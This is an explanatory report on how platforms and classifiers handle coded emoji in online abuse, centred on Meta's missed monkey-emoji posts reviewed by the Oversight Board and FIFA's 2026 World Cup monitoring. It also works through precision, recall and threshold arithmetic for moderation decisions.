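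Zhu and colleagues attribute the participants' mistakes mainly to cultural barriers, but their results only partly support this. Participants judged the sentiment correctly for 43.5% of the memes that required cultural knowledge and 53.0% of those that required only general knowledge. But they chose the correct explanation slightly more often for the cultural memes (59.7%) than for the others (54.0%). The researchers didn't give the explanation test to a group of Americans, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes came from culture and how many from difficult questions. Sentiment was hard to judge even for Americans, who agreed with the most common label only 66% of the time.

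Chinese participants chose GPT-4's wrong explanation 24.0% of the time and the misunderstanding that the American had predicted 17.1% of the time. This suggests that people aren't very good at predicting how outsiders will misread their jokes, though GPT-4's explanation may just have been more convincing. A moderation team that writes guidance for reviewers in another country could have the same problem.

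Telling a model which culture to consider doesn't reliably help. With an instruction to answer as an American, GPT-4o's score for choosing the correct explanation fell from 75.4% to 72.7%, and GLM-4V's fell from 52.8% to 46.7%, though some of their other scores improved. An instruction can change how a model uses what it has learned, but it doesn't supply a cultural reference the model hasn't learned.

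Only 27 of the memes were labeled "offensive", and the models didn't have to decide whether any of them broke a rule. The results therefore concern understanding rather than moderation. The study also tested only American memes, so it doesn't show whether Americans, or models trained mostly on English text, would miss the point of Chinese ones.

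## How Meta's systems handled the monkey emoji

In 2025, Meta left up two posts that used monkey emoji to compare Black people to monkeys. Its automated systems had flagged both as possible violations, dozens of people had reported them, and human reviewers had checked them on appeal. Meta removed the posts only after the Oversight Board chose them for review. The Board's account shows that misunderstanding the emoji was only one of several failures.

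### Emoji in the abuse of footballers

The *AI Research Study on Online Abuse* (2020) found that 29% of the racist messages it identified in tweets to footballers used emoji, a widely quoted figure. The Professional Footballers' Association (PFA), the players' union in England and Wales, ran the study with the data company Signify, which used machine learning to analyze 825,515 public tweets sent to 44 current and former players over six weeks. Signify found over 3,000 explicitly abusive messages in total. The PFA said Twitter's algorithms weren't effectively intercepting such posts, a problem it had already raised with Twitter.

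Racist posts with emoji were a small share of the tweets. At most, all of the 3,000 or so abusive messages were discriminatory. Of the discriminatory messages, 56% were racist, and 29% of those used emoji. That makes at most about 500 racist posts with emoji, or 0.06% of the tweets. The 29% also depends on how well Signify's own system recognized abusive emoji, and Signify sells the kind of monitoring service that the study recommends.

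Instagram, which Meta owns, had similar trouble in July 2021, after England lost the men's Euro 2020 final. People posted racist comments and emoji on the accounts of three Black England players. According to BBC News' *Instagram admits moderation mistake over racist comments* (2021), the BBC reported to Instagram a comment containing several orangutan emoji on Bukayo Saka's account. Within minutes, it received a notice that the comment "probably doesn't go against our guidelines". It asked for another review and got no answer.

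Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted that the technology for prioritizing reports had mistakenly marked some of these comments as benign, so they hadn't gone to human moderators. He said Instagram had fixed the problem. The BBC then reported several more racist comments and emoji to Instagram, and had received no results when it published its article.

### Two posts from May 2025

The Oversight Board's decision *Emojis Targeting Black People* (February 10, 2026) covers a Facebook video from Brazil and an Instagram comment from Ireland. The video is a scene from the film *The Hangover*, dubbed in Portuguese, in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labels the characters "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and refers to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption is a single monkey emoji. The post had more than 22,000 views.

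The Irish comment appeared under a video that condemned racism and had over 293,000 likes. In the video, an Instagram user described teenagers shouting a racist slur at a Black woman in the street. The commenter wrote that they wanted the situation to "blow up". They looked forward to having fun in the street with "all the" people, using monkey emoji to represent those people. They added more monkeys, along with laughing and praying emoji.

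Both posts went through the same stages:

| Stage | Brazilian video | Irish comment |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Picked out as a possible violation | Picked out as a possible violation |
| Classifier's decision | Harmless | No action, because the classifier couldn't confidently identify the language as English |
| User reports | 12 people reported it, but Meta didn't prioritize it for human review | 62 people reported it, but Meta didn't prioritize it for human review |
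| Appeal by users who had reported it | Human review kept it up | Human review kept it up |
| Selection by the Board | Meta reversed its decision and removed the video in July 2025 | Meta reversed its decision and removed the comment in July 2025 |

Meta's rules already covered both posts. Its hateful conduct policy bans comparing people to animals because of their race, and lists comparisons between Black people and apes as an example. Emoji can count as such a comparison.

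### Which mistakes the model made

Only the Brazilian case clearly shows a classifier misjudging what a post meant, and the emoji was a small part of the problem. To see the insult, a viewer has to combine the film scene, the labels and the caption, and know that fans have repeatedly compared Black players to monkeys. Someone who didn't know this might think the video was only mocking two rich clubs for fighting over young talent. Meta says its systems analyze every element of a post. If so, the classifier may have received all the pieces without connecting them, but the Board's account doesn't show which piece it missed.

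The classifier took no action on the Irish comment because of a problem identifying its language, so the case is weak evidence of whether it could have recognized the monkey emoji as hateful. The many emoji may have made the language harder to identify, but Meta didn't confirm this. More examples of hateful monkey emoji might not have helped, because Meta would also have needed a better language detector or a rule that sent uncertain cases to a multilingual model or a person.

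Meta also failed to prioritize either post for human review when users reported it. A fault in its tools kept the Brazilian post from being translated properly and sent it to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. It is unclear from the Board's account whether this happened before or during the appeal. Meta says it has fixed the fault.

Human reviewers also made mistakes. Meta's internal guidance lists the monkey and banana among emoji that can be used to compare people to animals. Under the same guidance, reviewers should also look at the main post and related comments. A reviewer who did this for the Irish comment would have learned that the video was about a Black woman facing racist abuse, which makes the commenter's meaning obvious. Meta attributed the errors to ambiguous context, incomplete reviews, misapplied guidance on emoji, and problems with language and tools, but the Board considered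 both violations clear.

The two cases show that human reviewers won't necessarily correct a classifier's mistakes, even when they have a relevant written rule. They don't show how often Meta makes such mistakes, especially as the Board selects cases that raise difficult or important questions.

### Why Meta limits automatic removals

Meta told the Board that it doesn't consider any emoji a violation in itself, because interpretations vary between users and regions. Its classifiers prioritize removing only explicit hateful conduct, to limit wrongful removals. Wrongful removals are a reasonable concern here, since many people use the monkey emoji to refer to actual monkeys. But coded uses are seldom explicit, so a classifier with this priority will tend to miss them.

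Meta also changed how it removes content. Before January 7, 2025, its systems could detect hateful posts and remove them automatically. They can still detect possible violations, but removals now depend on user reports and escalations from outside organizations that Meta calls Trusted Partners. Meta makes exceptions, for example in countries experiencing crises or for high-risk trends.

A system that depends on reports works only if someone sees a post, recognizes the insult and reports it. When the insult is a reply to a footballer, that person may be the victim. The PFA criticized social networks for this in 2020. In a group whose members enjoy the joke, there may be no report. In the two cases from 2025, people did report the posts, but Meta left them up.

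It is also unclear how much Meta depends on reports in practice. According to Meta's *Protecting Players and Fans during FIFA World Cup 2026™* (2026), the company removed 2.6 million pieces of hateful content from Facebook and Instagram between October and December 2025, and found more than 74% of them before anyone reported them. That seems hard to reconcile with what Meta told the Board. Perhaps the exceptions account for many removals, or perhaps Meta counts a post as "found" when a classifier detects it, even if removal has to wait for a report. The 74% is a share of the content that Meta removed, so it doesn't reflect hateful posts that Meta never caught.

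Meta's other published figures mainly concern the opposite mistake, acting against content that broke no rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that in a quarter of the previous year, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted. People posted hundreds of billions of items, so even 0.1% could be hundreds of millions of mistakes. These figures cover all of Meta's rules and have no separate results for emoji.

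Leaving up the Brazilian video and the Irish comment had no effect on precision, since precision counts only the posts that Meta acts on. Meta also estimates the prevalence of violating content, which could in principle reveal what its systems miss, but the estimate depends on people or models labelling a sample correctly. At the end of 2025, the estimate for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently because changes to Meta's reviewer training and workflows had affected how samples were labelled. If reviewers don't recognize a coded emoji, posts that violate the rules through that emoji will be missing from the estimate too.

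### Why a second opinion can't recover missed posts

Since January 2025, Meta has made more use of large language models in reviewing content. It told the Board that the models provide a second opinion on enforcement decisions, focusing on content already flagged for removal. Meta did not use them in the two monkey emoji cases. A second opinion could prevent some wrongful removals, but it can't catch a violating post that the first classifier missed.

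Suppose the first classifier flags a share r of harmful posts, and the language model confirms a share c of those. The recall of the whole system is then

final recall = r × c.

Because c can't be more than 1, final recall can't be higher than r, however good the language model is. For example, take 10,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful. These numbers are invented:

| | Harmful posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Precision | Recall |
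|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 60 | 100 | 38% | 60% |
| With a second opinion on flagged posts | 57 | 20 | 74% | 57% |

The language model's review nearly doubles precision but also removes three correct flags. The 40 harmful posts that the first classifier missed never reach the language model, and the Brazilian video would have been among them.

Two-stage systems can work well if the first stage misses very little, and OpenAI tunes its fast first classifiers that way. Meta's classifiers for hateful conduct do nearly the opposite if they prioritize explicit violations, because they discard ambiguous posts before those posts reach the model that might interpret them correctly.

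Meta could instead ask a language model about posts that users have reported but the classifier has passed. That would cost far less than checking every post, and both monkey emoji posts would have qualified. Meta could also use the model on appeals, or run it on a random sample of unflagged posts to estimate how many coded posts it misses.

Some evidence from another area suggests that language models can help Meta find content it had missed. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Meta's estimate of the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models it deployed to "close enforcement gaps". It doesn't report a similar result for hateful conduct, where meaning often depends more on context.

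### What people use the monkey emoji for

To find out how people use the monkey emoji, the Board examined the 150 public Facebook and Instagram posts containing it that got the most engagement between October 2024 and October 2025. The emoji most often accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or lighthearted pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users compared them to animals, while others used the emoji to describe or criticize racism. Some users who appeared to be Black used it humorously or to refer to themselves, though the Board couldn't verify who they were.

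Many of the relevant football posts used the monkey emoji to dehumanize people, often particular players, and a smaller number discussed or condemned racism. The emoji therefore seems more likely to be hateful in football posts than in posts overall. A classifier could take the topic into account, but it would still have to distinguish abuse of a player from objections to that abuse.

The Board gives no counts for any of these uses, so its research doesn't provide a base rate. The posts with the most engagement are also an unusual sample. The research didn't cover the comments under posts, where the Irish user wrote, and Meta may already have removed some of the worst examples. The 150 posts are better evidence of the variety of uses than of how common each one is.

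The Board received nine public comments that met its terms, and they showed a similar range of opinions. Eight came from the United States and Canada, and none from Brazil or Ireland. On the Oversight Board's comments page, *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2025), one person writes that relying on user reports after the harm has happened isn't enough. Another, whose comment begins with "ChatGPT said", argues that banning emoji would only make people find ways around the restrictions, and that Meta should restrict accounts that repeatedly spread hate.

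### The Board's recommendations and Meta's replies

The Board overturned Meta's original decisions and made three non-binding recommendations. Meta replied in an April 10, 2026 update to its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025).

| Recommendation | Meta's status | What Meta said |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the training data for hateful conduct and keep it updated with emoji examples in all languages | "Implementing in Full" | The data already includes hateful emoji across languages, and Meta generally updates it daily |
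| Coordinate existing measures against hate campaigns, to protect people who are targeted but not named | "Work Meta Already Does" | Existing rules on harassment and hateful conduct cover this |
| Monitor hateful emoji before, during and after major sporting events | "Implementing in Full" | Dedicated teams will monitor events and may look for violations before users report them |

Board member Julie Owono assessed these replies in *Meta Action on Emoji-Based Racism is Welcome as World Cup Begins* (Owono, 2026) on June 11, the tournament's opening day. Owono welcomed the first and third commitments but considered the second reply inadequate, because an abusive campaign may target a player without naming them. In those cases Meta relies on its hate speech rules, which Owono considers insufficient on their own.

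Meta's first reply deserves more skepticism than Owono gave it. The Board had asked for detailed results of an audit and the improvements Meta would make as a result. Meta promised only to "consider how to share relevant insights" about its training data in a confidential update. Owono described this as a commitment to share them. Even if Meta shares them, outsiders won't be able to check how many emoji examples the data contains, or in which languages.

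Meta updates its classifiers' training data every day, but the labels can still be wrong. Some of the data comes from reports that people have reviewed. If reviewers wrongly mark a monkey emoji as harmless, as they did in both cases, and nobody corrects the label, the next version of the classifier could learn the same mistake. Meta also plans to add samples of content that its newer AI systems have acted on, so those systems' errors could spread in the same way. Meta says it continuously monitors the classifiers' precision, but that wouldn't reveal hateful posts they had learned to allow.

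### Meta's newer AI systems

In March 2026, a month after the Board's decision, Meta (2026) announced more advanced AI systems for enforcing its rules. It said the systems could adapt to cultural nuance and to "rapidly changing and regionally specific code words, emoji meanings, and slang". It also said they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered around 80 languages.

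If the claim about emoji is true, these systems could address one of the main weaknesses of older classifiers. But none of the test results that Meta published with the announcement measures it:

| Subject | Result reported by Meta |
|---|---|
| Attempts to steal login details | Found and stopped 5,000 a day that no review team had caught |
| Impersonation of celebrities | Helped reduce user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80% |
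| Adult sexual solicitation | Caught twice as much violating content as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes |
| Scam ads and other serious violations in ads | Reduced views by 7% |

The result for sexual solicitation is the most relevant to coded emoji, because such messages sometimes contain emoji. Meta doesn't report how many of the messages did, or whether the system had to interpret the emoji. Readers also can't work out the system's recall from "twice as much", since it could have caught 20% of violations where people caught 10%, or 80% where people caught 40%.

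A companion page, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), follows the claim about emoji and slang with an example of early tests "finding these nuances". In that example, the system detected a fake sporting goods store from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. This is useful, but it has little to do with interpreting a monkey emoji in a football post.

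Support for more languages wouldn't necessarily have helped with the Irish comment either, since it was in English. Meta hasn't published a test of the new systems on short comments full of emoji.

Meta says it will switch to the new systems only after they consistently outperform its current methods. It compares their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. For emoji, the value of this comparison depends on whether those reviewers know the communities involved.

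In its April reply to the Board, Meta said it would use its classifiers "in tandem with the advanced AI and human review" for the time being. This leaves open whether the new AI will examine posts that the classifiers have passed, as it would need to do to catch what they missed. In June, MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) relayed a report that Meta would send more of its human review requests to language models by the end of the year. If those requests include appeals, a model might make the kind of decision that reviewers got wrong in the Brazilian and Irish cases.

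### The 2026 World Cup

The World Cup in June and July 2026 was the first big test of Meta's promise to monitor emoji at sporting events. Before the tournament, Meta described filters that let users hide comments containing offensive words or emoji, and said it would keep enforcing its rules against abuse. It has promised to update the Board on its World Cup measures in a future report. There appear to be no public figures yet for how many abusive emoji those measures caught or how many harmless ones they removed. FIFA (2026), world football's governing body, has published totals from its own monitoring service, though.

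The best evidence so far comes from four new cases, announced in the Oversight Board's *Board to Analyze Racism Against Soccer Players Online During Major Sports Events* (2026) on December 1. They concern Facebook posts and comments about the French player Kylian Mbappé and the Brazilian player Vinícius Júnior:

| Content | What Meta did at first | What Meta did after the Board took the case |
|---|---|---|
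| A post about Mbappé's reflections on racist attacks, including being called a monkey | Removed it | Restored it |
| A post about Vinícius Júnior's success and the racism he has faced, including monkey chants | Removed it | Restored it |
| A comment condemning a politician's remarks and saying it is wrong to call Mbappé a monkey | Removed it | Restored it |
| A German comment describing a European team as "eleven bags of coal and birds of paradise" | Left it up after users reported it | Removed it |

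Meta's extra measures for the World Cup had surfaced the first three items, all of which discussed or opposed racism. The fourth, which appears to insult players of African descent, used a less familiar comparison. A system that reacted strongly to explicit racist terms but didn't account for who used them and why would make these mistakes. ChatGPT showed a similar weakness in 2023, when it labelled as hateful nearly half of the HatemojiCheck statements that objected to slurs. But Meta hasn't explained how its measures selected the posts, and four cases chosen by the Board can't show how common either mistake was.

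The Board's announcement describes words, but the same risk applies to emoji, because the Board's earlier research found people using the monkey emoji to talk about racism they had encountered. If Meta responded to the 2025 cases by making its systems more sensitive to the emoji alone, it could catch more comments like the Irish one, but it could also remove posts by players who repeat the abuse they received in order to condemn it.

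## Blanket suspicion or blind spots: the tradeoff

If Meta had removed every comment containing a monkey emoji, it would have caught both posts it missed in 2025. It would also have removed comments on zoos' pages about real monkeys and players' posts describing abuse they had received. Ignoring the emoji avoids those mistakes but leaves the abuse up. The best policy between these extremes depends mainly on how often the emoji is harmful in a given setting and how bad each kind of mistake is.

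### One million comments with the same emoji

In an invented example, one million comments contain a certain emoji, and 20,000 of them (2%) are hateful. A rule that flags every comment with that emoji has 100% recall but only 2% precision, because it also flags 980,000 harmless comments.

A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate does much better. It flags 18,000 of the hateful comments and misses 2,000. It also flags 49,000 of the harmless ones, so nearly three in four of its 67,000 flags are still wrong (27% precision).

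The results change greatly with the base rate. Suppose the emoji is a monkey, and that 20% of the comments containing it are hateful on a footballer's page after a lost match, compared with 0.1% on a zoo's page. For a million such comments in each setting, the same classifier would produce these results:

| Setting | Share hateful | Hateful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Precision | Wrong flags per correct flag |
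|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footballer's page after a lost match | 20% | 180,000 | 40,000 | 82% | 0.2 |
| Average page | 2% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% | 2.7 |
| Zoo's page | 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 56 |

A flag multiplies the odds that a comment is hateful by the recall divided by the false positive rate, here 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. On the footballer's page, the odds are 1 to 4 before a flag and 18 to 4 after it. On the zoo's page, they are 1 to 999 before a flag and 18 to 999 after it. For half of the flags on the zoo's page to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

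The last column of the table shows when automatic removal is worthwhile. Let M be the harm of leaving up a hateful comment and W the harm of removing a harmless one. Removing whatever the classifier flags is better than doing nothing if

M / W > wrong flags / correct flags.

On the average page, leaving up a hateful comment would have to be at least 2.7 times as bad as removing a harmless one. On the zoo's page, it would have to be 56 times as bad.

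Removing everything is much harder to justify. On the average page, it would catch 2,000 more hateful comments than the classifier but remove 931,000 more harmless ones, so a miss would have to be more than 465 times as bad as a wrongful removal. Even on the footballer's page, a miss would have to be more than 38 times as bad.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for individual comments. If a comment has a probability p of being hateful, removing it does more good than harm when pM > (1 − p)W, or

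p > W / (W + M).

If a wrongful removal and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 implies that a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss.

### Abuse at the 2026 World Cup

FIFA uses a system of this kind to protect players, coaches and match officials. Barbeau (2026) explains in *Les abus sur les réseaux sociaux contre les joueurs* that Signify, the company behind the PFA's 2020 study, designed and runs the service. AI monitors posts aimed at the participants' accounts, and Signify's analysts review what it flags.

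In the group stage of the 2026 World Cup, the service scanned over 6 million posts and comments and sent 225,000 to human reviewers, according to FIFA (2026). The reviewers judged about 89,000 of these abusive, so about 40% of the flags were correct.

By the end of the tournament, the service had analyzed 17.1 million posts and comments and verified about 240,000 as abusive, according to Ammon News' *More than half of monitored players and officials received abusive messages* (2026). People had reviewed 477,000, according to the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية's *تحليل 17 مليون منشور في كأس العالم .. 240 ألفا مسيئة* (2026). On these figures, about 50% of the flags were correct. But the day before the final, FIFA (2026) had already reported more than half a million reviewed messages. It is unclear why the later figure is lower.

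FIFA's report on the 2022 World Cup and the figures that the football magazine FourFourTwo published for the 2025 Club World Cup allow a comparison:

| Tournament | Posts analyzed | Reviewed by people | Found abusive | Share of reviewed posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 World Cup | 20 million | 434,000 | 19,600 | 4.5% |
| 2025 Club World Cup | 5.9 million | 179,517 | 20,587 (reported to platforms) | 11% |
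| 2026 World Cup, group stage | 6 million | 225,000 | 89,000 | 40% |
| 2026 World Cup, whole tournament | 17.1 million | 477,000 | 240,000 | 50% |

Fewer false alarms explain only a small part of the improvement in precision since 2022. Reviewers rejected about 414,000 flagged posts in 2022 and 237,000 in 2026, which implies that the false positive rate fell from about 2.1% to 1.4%. If the share of posts that were abusive had stayed at its 2022 level, that change would have raised precision only to about 7%.

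Most of the increase came from a twelvefold rise in the number of posts that reviewers found abusive. That rise may reflect more abuse, better detection by the service, or a broader definition applied by reviewers. FIFA attributes part of the group-stage rise to better detection and notes that the tournament had grown from 32 to 48 teams.

These figures cover all kinds of abuse and include no separate results for emoji, which Barbeau mentions only as one of several ways to send abuse. Racist posts made up 12% of the total, according to Ammon News. That is roughly 29,000 posts, or 0.17% of everything the service analyzed. Excluding general abuse, racism's share was 20%. الاقتصادية compares this with the 11% that FIFA reported for the group stage, but the two percentages probably have different denominators, so they don't show that racism's share nearly doubled.

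The service's recall is unknown because FIFA has not published an estimate of how much abuse the service missed. If 0.1% of the roughly 16.6 million unreviewed posts were abusive, the service found about 94% of all the abuse, but if 1% were, it found only 59%. FIFA could distinguish between these cases by having people check a random sample of 5,000 unreviewed posts, which would contain about 5 abusive posts in the first case and about 50 in the second.

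The base rate also varies between people. Of the 1,606 people monitored in 2026, about half received no detected abusive messages, while one received more than 10,000. Volume varies by match too, and in FIFA's 2022 timeline it ranged from 4,206 for Morocco against Spain to 12,823 for England against France. These are presumably flagged posts, since the listed matches add up to far more than the 19,600 posts verified as abusive that year. A single threshold for every account and every day of a tournament would ignore these differences.

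### Who bears the cost of wrong flags

People who often use a sign harmlessly get more of the wrong flags, even if the classifier has the same false positive rate for everyone. Suppose one community writes 5% of all comments but 40% of the harmless comments containing an emoji. In the million-comment example, it would receive 40% of the 49,000 wrong flags, or 19,600. If the platform also suspends accounts after repeated flags, some members could lose their accounts without breaking a rule.

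One such community is the people the sign is meant to insult, who may quote abuse to condemn it or use the sign about themselves. Classifiers have trouble with such posts. ChatGPT had trouble with the objections to slurs in HatemojiCheck, and Meta had trouble with posts about racism during the 2026 World Cup.

Sex educators have a similar problem. A post about contraception might use the eggplant emoji in its coded sense, and a classifier that interprets the emoji correctly could still flag the post if it treats all sexual meaning as a violation. A better dictionary of coded senses wouldn't help, because the classifier is misapplying the rule. If the platform hides the post without telling the author, they may never learn that the emoji was the reason.

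Political speech is also at risk. In October 2023, after the war in Gaza began, Instagram users reported that the app was hiding comments containing the Palestinian flag emoji. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone confirmed to The Intercept that Instagram hid comments that used the flag in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules, and said the company had no new policy on flag emoji. He cited Meta's rules on dangerous organizations and its ban on celebrating anyone's death. Someone who posts a flag under news of an attack might be celebrating the deaths or expressing sympathy with civilians on one side, and the emoji alone doesn't show which.

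The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that Meta had lowered the level of certainty its systems needed to hide hostile comments. After a surge in hateful comments, the company cut the threshold from the usual 80% to 40% for much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. This may explain why Instagram hid some harmless comments containing the flag, though this is an inference.

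If the scores were well calibrated, the 80% threshold implied that wrongly hiding a comment was four times as bad as leaving up a hostile one. Lowering the threshold to 25% implied that leaving up a hostile comment was three times as bad as wrongly hiding one, a twelvefold change in the ratio. Three in four comments that only just reached the new threshold would have been harmless.

Calibration matters here because a classifier may give hostile comments lower scores in languages it handles poorly. In that case, a lower threshold could partly correct the error, but it would also hide more harmless comments from people in the Palestinian territories. Meta would need separate error rates for each language and region to know whether the correction had worked.

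### The harm of missed abuse

In July 2026, the players' union FIFPRO described "a growing pattern of abuse" against World Cup players on social media and in person, according to the Associated Press article *FIFPro union says players at World Cup need more protection* (2026). The union said much of the abuse was racist but gave no specific examples. After Morocco eliminated the Netherlands, the Dutch football association said some of its players had suffered racist treatment.

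According to FIFA's final figures, the accounts of 2,905 users met the threshold for a criminal investigation, and FIFA referred 786 of them to law enforcement. Investigators prioritized 232 accounts with threats that might pose a real security risk. Missing such a threat could do far more harm than removing a harmless joke.

High recall may not be enough for people who receive a lot of abuse. If someone received 10,000 abusive posts and a filter caught 90% of them, that person could still see 1,000. An average over all users would hide this, because most people receive few or no abusive posts.

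Missed abuse can also silence people. The Oversight Board cites a warning from a United Nations expert on freedom of expression that inflammatory speech encourages self-censorship. A platform that tries to protect speech by leaving abuse up may therefore lead some people to stop posting. This effect is hard to measure because analysts can count removed comments but not comments that people never wrote.

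The case for strict rules is strongest in services for children. A child may not recognize a sexual approach, and a classifier that misses one could leave the child open to very serious harm. If a service considers a miss 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking a message, it should block any message whose probability of being a sexual approach is at least 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. Wrongly blocking a joke that uses the peach emoji does the child little harm, especially in a game or a homework helper, where few conversations depend on that emoji.

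A strict rule can also block a teenager who is asking about sex or trying to report abuse, which may be just as harmful as missing an adult's approach to a child. A service could reduce this risk by blocking suspicious messages from adult strangers more readily than a child's own questions, and by showing a source of help instead of only an error message. It should also avoid punishing the child on the basis of a low score, because a 1% threshold may be reasonable for holding back a message but would be far too low for accusing someone of a crime.

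### Why codes have to stay readable

People who use a coded sign need their audience to understand it. A commenter who insults a footballer with an emoji usually wants other fans, and often the player, to recognize the insult. Moderators who know the same communities can learn to recognize it too, and can add examples to a classifier's training data. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) found that more heavily disguised messages were generally harder both to detect and to understand, though its tests used language models in place of human readers.

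This limit is weaker in small groups. Two friends can agree on a private meaning for an emoji, as many people in Wiseman and Gould's survey had done. A moderator may have no public explanation to consult and too few examples to train a classifier. If the platform can't read the messages because they are encrypted, it may have no examples at all.

Classifiers are better placed to detect coded harassment of strangers than secret cooperation between people who know each other. An insult aimed at a stranger usually has to make sense to that stranger, who can then report it, but two people arranging an illegal sale need only understand each other, and neither has a reason to report the conversation.

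Moderators also need time to learn a new code. Someone has to notice it, people have to agree on what it means and label examples, and developers have to retrain and test the classifier. If people use a code at a steady rate for T days and the update takes L days, the new classifier can catch at most

(T − L) / T

of the uses as they happen. With an update time of 14 days, that is 77% for a code that lasts 60 days. For a code that people use only during one weekend of matches, it is zero.

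Updating a classifier too quickly is also risky. A system trained on the early claims about the OK sign, for example, would have flagged many innocent people.

### Options between removing everything and ignoring the sign

A platform has options between removing a suspicious comment and leaving it alone. The Oversight Board judges Meta's decisions partly by the human rights principle that a restriction on speech should be the least intrusive one that works. The Board considered removal necessary for the two monkey emoji posts because labels or warning screens wouldn't have given enough protection. For more ambiguous posts, it encouraged Meta to explore milder measures.

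Each measure can have its own threshold. Let B be the harm that an action prevents if the comment is hateful, and C the harm that it causes if the comment is harmless. The action is better than doing nothing when the probability of hate is above C / (B + C). The following values for B and C are invented:

| Action | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the sender to reconsider | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
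| Hide the comment until the account owner chooses to see it | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| Remove the comment | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Suspend the sender's account | 15 | 150 | 91% |

In the earlier example, a flagged comment on the average page had a 27% chance of being hateful. With these values, that would justify asking the sender to reconsider, but not hiding the comment. On the footballer's page, where the chance was 82%, a flag would justify removing the comment but not suspending the sender. On the zoo's page, where it was 1.8%, the platform should do nothing.

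**Prompts to reconsider** 

are the mildest of these measures, since a sender who meant no harm can ignore one. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico tested them on Twitter in a randomized experiment published in 2022. People who received prompts before posting something potentially offensive posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than people who didn't. The benefit was real but small, and the experiment concerned offensive language in general, not emoji.

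Instagram may also notify users that it has flagged their comment and offer them the chance to delete it. Meta told the Board that it couldn't confirm whether the Irish commenter had received such a notice, because it doesn't keep that data for more than 30 days. A notice would probably have had little effect on someone who was openly looking forward to racist harassment. Such notices are more likely to help people who don't realize how others will interpret an emoji.

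Another option is to remove a post only if it contains something else besides the emoji that breaks the rules. In 2019, after headlines claimed that Facebook and Instagram had banned the eggplant and peach emoji, Facebook explained that it would remove a post with a sexual emoji only if the post also asked for or offered sex, nude pictures or sexual chat, even indirectly. Meta revises its rules often, so the current wording may differ. Under the 2019 rule, a sex educator could use the eggplant emoji in a post about contraception as long as the post didn't solicit anyone.

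Suppose that, in the million-comment example, a second element appears in 60% of the hateful comments and 1% of the harmless ones. A rule that required both elements would flag 12,000 hateful comments and 9,800 harmless ones, for a precision of 55%, twice the classifier's. But it would miss 8,000 hateful comments instead of 2,000. It would also miss replies that consist only of an emoji, such as the rat under the Jewish family's photo, unless the second element could come from the post being answered.

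Thresholds that vary by setting can account for differences in the base rate of abuse. A platform could lower its threshold for comments on a player's account after a match and restore it a few days later. A lower threshold is easiest to justify when the setting is narrow and the evidence is recent. Applying one to a whole region affects many people who have nothing to do with the abuse. If the classifier already receives information about the account and the match, its scores may reflect the higher base rate, and lowering the threshold too would count the same evidence twice.

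User-chosen filters let the person receiving comments decide part of what gets blocked. With Instagram's comment filters, a footballer can block the monkey emoji while a zoo allows it, and neither needs a classifier that can distinguish the two uses. But the footballer will also miss supportive comments that use the emoji to describe racism. The filter protects only the footballer's own page, and the footballer has to know which signs to block.

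FIFA offers teams a similar service, which automatically hides comments from everyone except the sender. During the 2026 World Cup, it scanned 60.7 million comments on official channels and hid 9.2 million, or 15%. The hidden comments include spam, and FIFA doesn't report how many were harmless. The figures show that hiding comments is practical on a large scale, but they don't measure its accuracy.

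Human review can correct a classifier's mistakes before they do harm, but it takes time. If each of the 477,000 reviews at the 2026 World Cup had taken 30 seconds, together they would have taken about 4,000 hours, or roughly 13 people working eight hours a day for the whole tournament. FIFA can afford that, but a large social network has far more posts to check. The Board suggested a fast track for appeals connected to sporting events, which would at least direct reviewers' time to periods when abuse is common.

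Frequent retraining helps a classifier keep up with new codes, but in Kirk and colleagues' study it reduced missed hate much more than false positives. A platform therefore needs new examples of both hateful uses and harmless ones, including jokes, quotations and objections to abuse. It also has to remove or relabel old examples when a sign's meaning changes, or the classifier may keep flagging the sign long after most people have stopped using it as an insult.
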